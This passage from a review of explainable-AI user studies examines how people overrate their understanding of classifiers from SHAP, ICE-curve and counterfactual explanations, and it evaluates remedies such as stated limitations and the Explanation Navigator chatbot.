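The explanations may not have caused the rise from 4.33 to 4.75. The same people gave both ratings, and by the second they had spent longer with the loans and had been able to try out requests of their own. Chromik and colleagues had no control group that did these things without seeing explanations.

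The later drop from 4.75 to 3.64 doesn't measure how much online participants had overrated their understanding at first. Their final rating was lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanations. They are unlikely to have known less about the program by then, so they had probably become stricter about what counts as understanding.

*Better Together?* (2024), a study of novices learning about an AI system, reports a similar change of standard. Participants first rated their understanding after reading a short introduction. They then discovered gaps in their knowledge through the explanations, filled some of them, and realised they couldn't look at everything. Their second ratings were cautious because they now knew how much there was to understand. The study suggests this could explain why people without explanations sometimes rate their understanding higher than people with faithful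 ones. Papenmeier found this pattern for two of her three filters, though the differences could have been due to chance.

Chromik and colleagues' test was also short and demanding. Someone could know the relative importance of the features, which is what a rating of 4 meant, and still put a loan in the wrong one of five risk ranges. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The actual standard deviations were 1.05 and 1.20, so luck could account for all the differences between people within each group. The test can show that the groups did better than chance, but it is little help in telling which individuals understood more.

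Another problem is that each SHAP explanation accounts for one loan, while the test covered new ones. The seven columns that the program used allow 384 combinations of values, and participants saw 16 requests at a time. Someone could have read every explanation correctly and still not known what the program would do with another combination. Comparing the ratings with the test is fair because the rating scale referred to the whole program, but the low scores don't show that people misread the explanations they saw.

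Everyone in the experiment saw real SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether faithful explanations inflate people's ratings more or less than unfaithful ones. People might have given the same ratings to a table with random shading. The explanations were also only partly faithful, since SHAP values don't show how features interact and the table left out effects smaller than one percentage point.

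Baer and colleagues found a similar gap with a much simpler pattern. Even when the shading was all in the right place, more than twice as many people said they understood the AI as could describe the pattern it used. Some who said they understood it may have meant only that they understood it partly.

### From a few loans to a rule

Six of Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants thought aloud as they explored the table. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other details, but after loading more requests, he found a request that broke this rule. Others made rules from two features, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed that a third feature, such as gender, also mattered.

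Some people assumed that a feature always affects the risk in one direction, so each additional dependent should change it the same way. When they found a case that didn't fit, they called the program "illogical". All six realised that the features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some also said it was hard to decide when an unusual loan should change their view of the whole program.

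### Conclusions that a true explanation doesn't support

People also misread explanations that are completely accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) made sure every explanation was faithful by taking it directly from one of two readable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index. Each of the 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation for one of the models.

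For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a chart of feature importance shows how much the model relies on body mass index, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the right response to a statement about the direction is "cannot infer".

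| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on the statement it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one person's prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | Its equation or its tree | 50% |

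People did much worse on the statements that couldn't be judged from the explanations, for which the correct response was "cannot infer". They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% chose the correct response, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three responses. They did significantly worse with the other three kinds of explanation. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

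The researchers conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more misleading it is. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, but the one with the models themselves doesn't. People found the equation and the tree hard to understand, yet they were not significantly better at recognising what these left out than with the two easiest explanations.

People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to a statement that the explanation left open were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The difference was significant for feature importance and for the models themselves. Part of the difference may be due to people choosing "cannot infer" when they were unsure. Participants with low overall confidence chose it only slightly more often than average, which is evidence against this, but people could still have used it to mean "don't know" on individual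 statements.

In the interviews that preceded *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues showed people an ICE curve, which plots how a classifier's output for one person changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The curve is completely faithful to the classifier because it consists of the classifier's own outputs. All nine participants took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of how much that feature had affected the applicant's current score.

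A steep curve doesn't mean that the feature contributed much to an applicant's score. Suppose an applicant's score would climb steeply, from 10 to 60, as their share of on-time payments rose. If their actual share is about average, their payment record may have barely moved their score away from the average. All nine participants also assumed that one applicant's curve would apply to other applicants.

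### Explanations that people barely read

People can't learn from a faithful explanation if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion, and then answered again. Most of them also saw how much each fact about the student had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

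In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check and saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

These figures probably exaggerate how careless people were. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden it too well. Many of the quick decisions were also probably easy ones, since people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds.

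People in the study took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them. They may therefore overlook an explanation that shows a classifier reaching the right answer for a bad reason, since they have little cause to check a right answer. The study didn't test how well people understood the AI, so it can't show whether those who skipped the explanations still felt they understood it.

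### Explaining it oneself, and seeing the score

In Chromik and colleagues' study, writing an explanation lowered people's confidence when a researcher was present. The supervised group's average rating fell by 0.65 points, and 48% of the group lowered their rating. In the online group, only 25% did, and the average fall of 0.14 points was not statistically significant. The supervised group spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing and the online group 6.7, so the exercise may lower confidence only if people put effort into it. Supervised participants may also have been more modest because someone was watching.

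There is no good evidence that writing also improved their understanding, because everyone wrote an explanation and took the test only once. The supervised group got 0.19 more questions right than the online group, which could easily be due to chance. The supervised group's predictions were significantly closer to the right answers, but they had also spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, while the online group spent 3.8.

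Seeing their test results lowered participants' confidence in both groups. In the online group, the average rating fell by 0.99 points and 67% of participants lowered theirs. In the supervised group, the average fell by 0.37 points and 45% lowered theirs. Answering the questions had made little difference by itself, so people seem to have needed the score to notice how often they were wrong.

Some participants may have lowered their ratings too much. Online participants tended to lower theirs even when they got five of the eight questions right, nearly twice the average score. Luck strongly influenced individual scores, so feedback on only eight questions can easily mislead someone about what they know.

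Chromik and colleagues didn't give participants a second test, so it is unclear whether they learned from their mistakes. One participant thought he would understand the program much better if he repeated the task. In a final questionnaire, 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, but these answers are also self-ratings.

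Correcting how people judge themselves can also backfire. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial for people who overestimate how well they perform a task with an AI's help. The tutorial reduced this overestimation, but it led some people who had underestimated their performance to overestimate it. The study looked at task performance, not understanding of the AI.

### Stating what an explanation leaves out

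A short warning can prevent a specific misreading of an explanation. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. An AI had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read explanations, for example, that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

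People who read these explanations were more willing to recommend things like buying a plant than people who saw only the prediction. But they were no more likely to expect that employees with plants earn more. The explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes a higher salary, but not about what correlates with it.

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note saying that the AI had learned correlations and that its explanations weren't about causes. Among people who read explanations, the note lowered recommendations to about the level given by people who saw only the prediction. The note corrected a false belief about salaries, but the experiment didn't test whether people understood the AI better. The researchers had also invented the features instead of taking them from real data.

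Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students had read a similar warning about correlations, but they still approved a classifier that used race, which the explanation had left out. A warning may work only if it addresses the mistake people are about to make. Someone who knows that a list of rules shows correlations may still assume that the classifier uses only the facts on the list.

*Why not both?* (2023) reports that telling people how certain a classifier was about each prediction also made them rate their understanding more conservatively. Their ratings were 4.6% higher when the classifier was confident than when it wasn't. But a classifier's confidence in a prediction is different from the fidelity of an explanation. Han and colleagues showed people fidelity scores, but measured only how the scores affected trust. There is little evidence on whether stating an explanation's fidelity makes people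 less overconfident or helps them predict the classifier's output.

### More explanations are not enough

One way to address the gaps in a single explanation is to offer several. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations to reduce misreadings. But in the *Explanation Navigator* interviews, a second explanation sometimes reinforced a mistake. One participant had wrongly inferred from an ICE curve which features mattered most. When a feature importance chart appeared to agree, the participant took this as confirmation that the curve could show feature importance.

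He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared ways of giving people access to five kinds of explanation. They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications with help from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanations. The others used a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4.

Participants took 62 minutes on average with the GPT-4 chatbot and 34 with the dashboard. According to the abstract, chatbots can improve understanding, but in the main test, self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. On an objective measure, people did worse with the GPT-4 chatbot than with any of the other explanation tools. This measure compared SHAP's ranking with the three features that people said had most influenced their own decisions.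 It therefore partly reflects whether people decided the way the AI did, and someone could understand the AI but choose to decide differently.

The explanations also made people less likely to stand by their own correct answers. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, participants without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. They didn't ask people to rate their understanding again after a test, so the experiment doesn't show the illusion directly.

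Fluent text can raise confidence much more than understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, reading GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised 28 people's average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's explanations may not have been faithful, which could partly explain why accuracy barely improved.

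### A chatbot that corrects misreadings

Xuan and colleagues designed Explanation Navigator, a chatbot, to correct a user's misreading before adding more information. If a user looks at an ICE curve and asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains why the curve can't show this, then provides a feature importance chart.

To test the chatbot, the researchers showed 316 participants either feature importance charts or ICE curves for two applicants for a higher credit card limit. A third saw only the explanation and a brief description of it. Another third also used a limited version of the chatbot, which said what the explanation couldn't show but didn't provide a different explanation. The rest used the full version. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

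Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanations could answer four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Explanation and type of question | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
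| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits of the explanations improved people's actual understanding of them, and adding a suitable second explanation improved it further. Users of the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, for both kinds of explanation, so they hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

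Some of the improvement over the group without a chatbot could come from practice, since participants with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and those without one spent about 10. The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that answered questions without pointing out misreadings. The comparison between the two versions of the chatbot is more convincing, because people spent about as long with each and asked a similar number of questions.

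The chatbot may also have prepared people for this particular test, because its instructions included common mistakes from the interviews and the test covered the same kinds of mistakes. It is unclear whether the chatbot would help people recognise other unsupported conclusions or predict the classifier's decisions. Even with the full chatbot, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

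Xuan and colleagues didn't ask people how confident they were in their answers, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot reduced overconfidence. All three groups rated the explanations about equally easy to understand, even though the group that used the full chatbot understood them much better.
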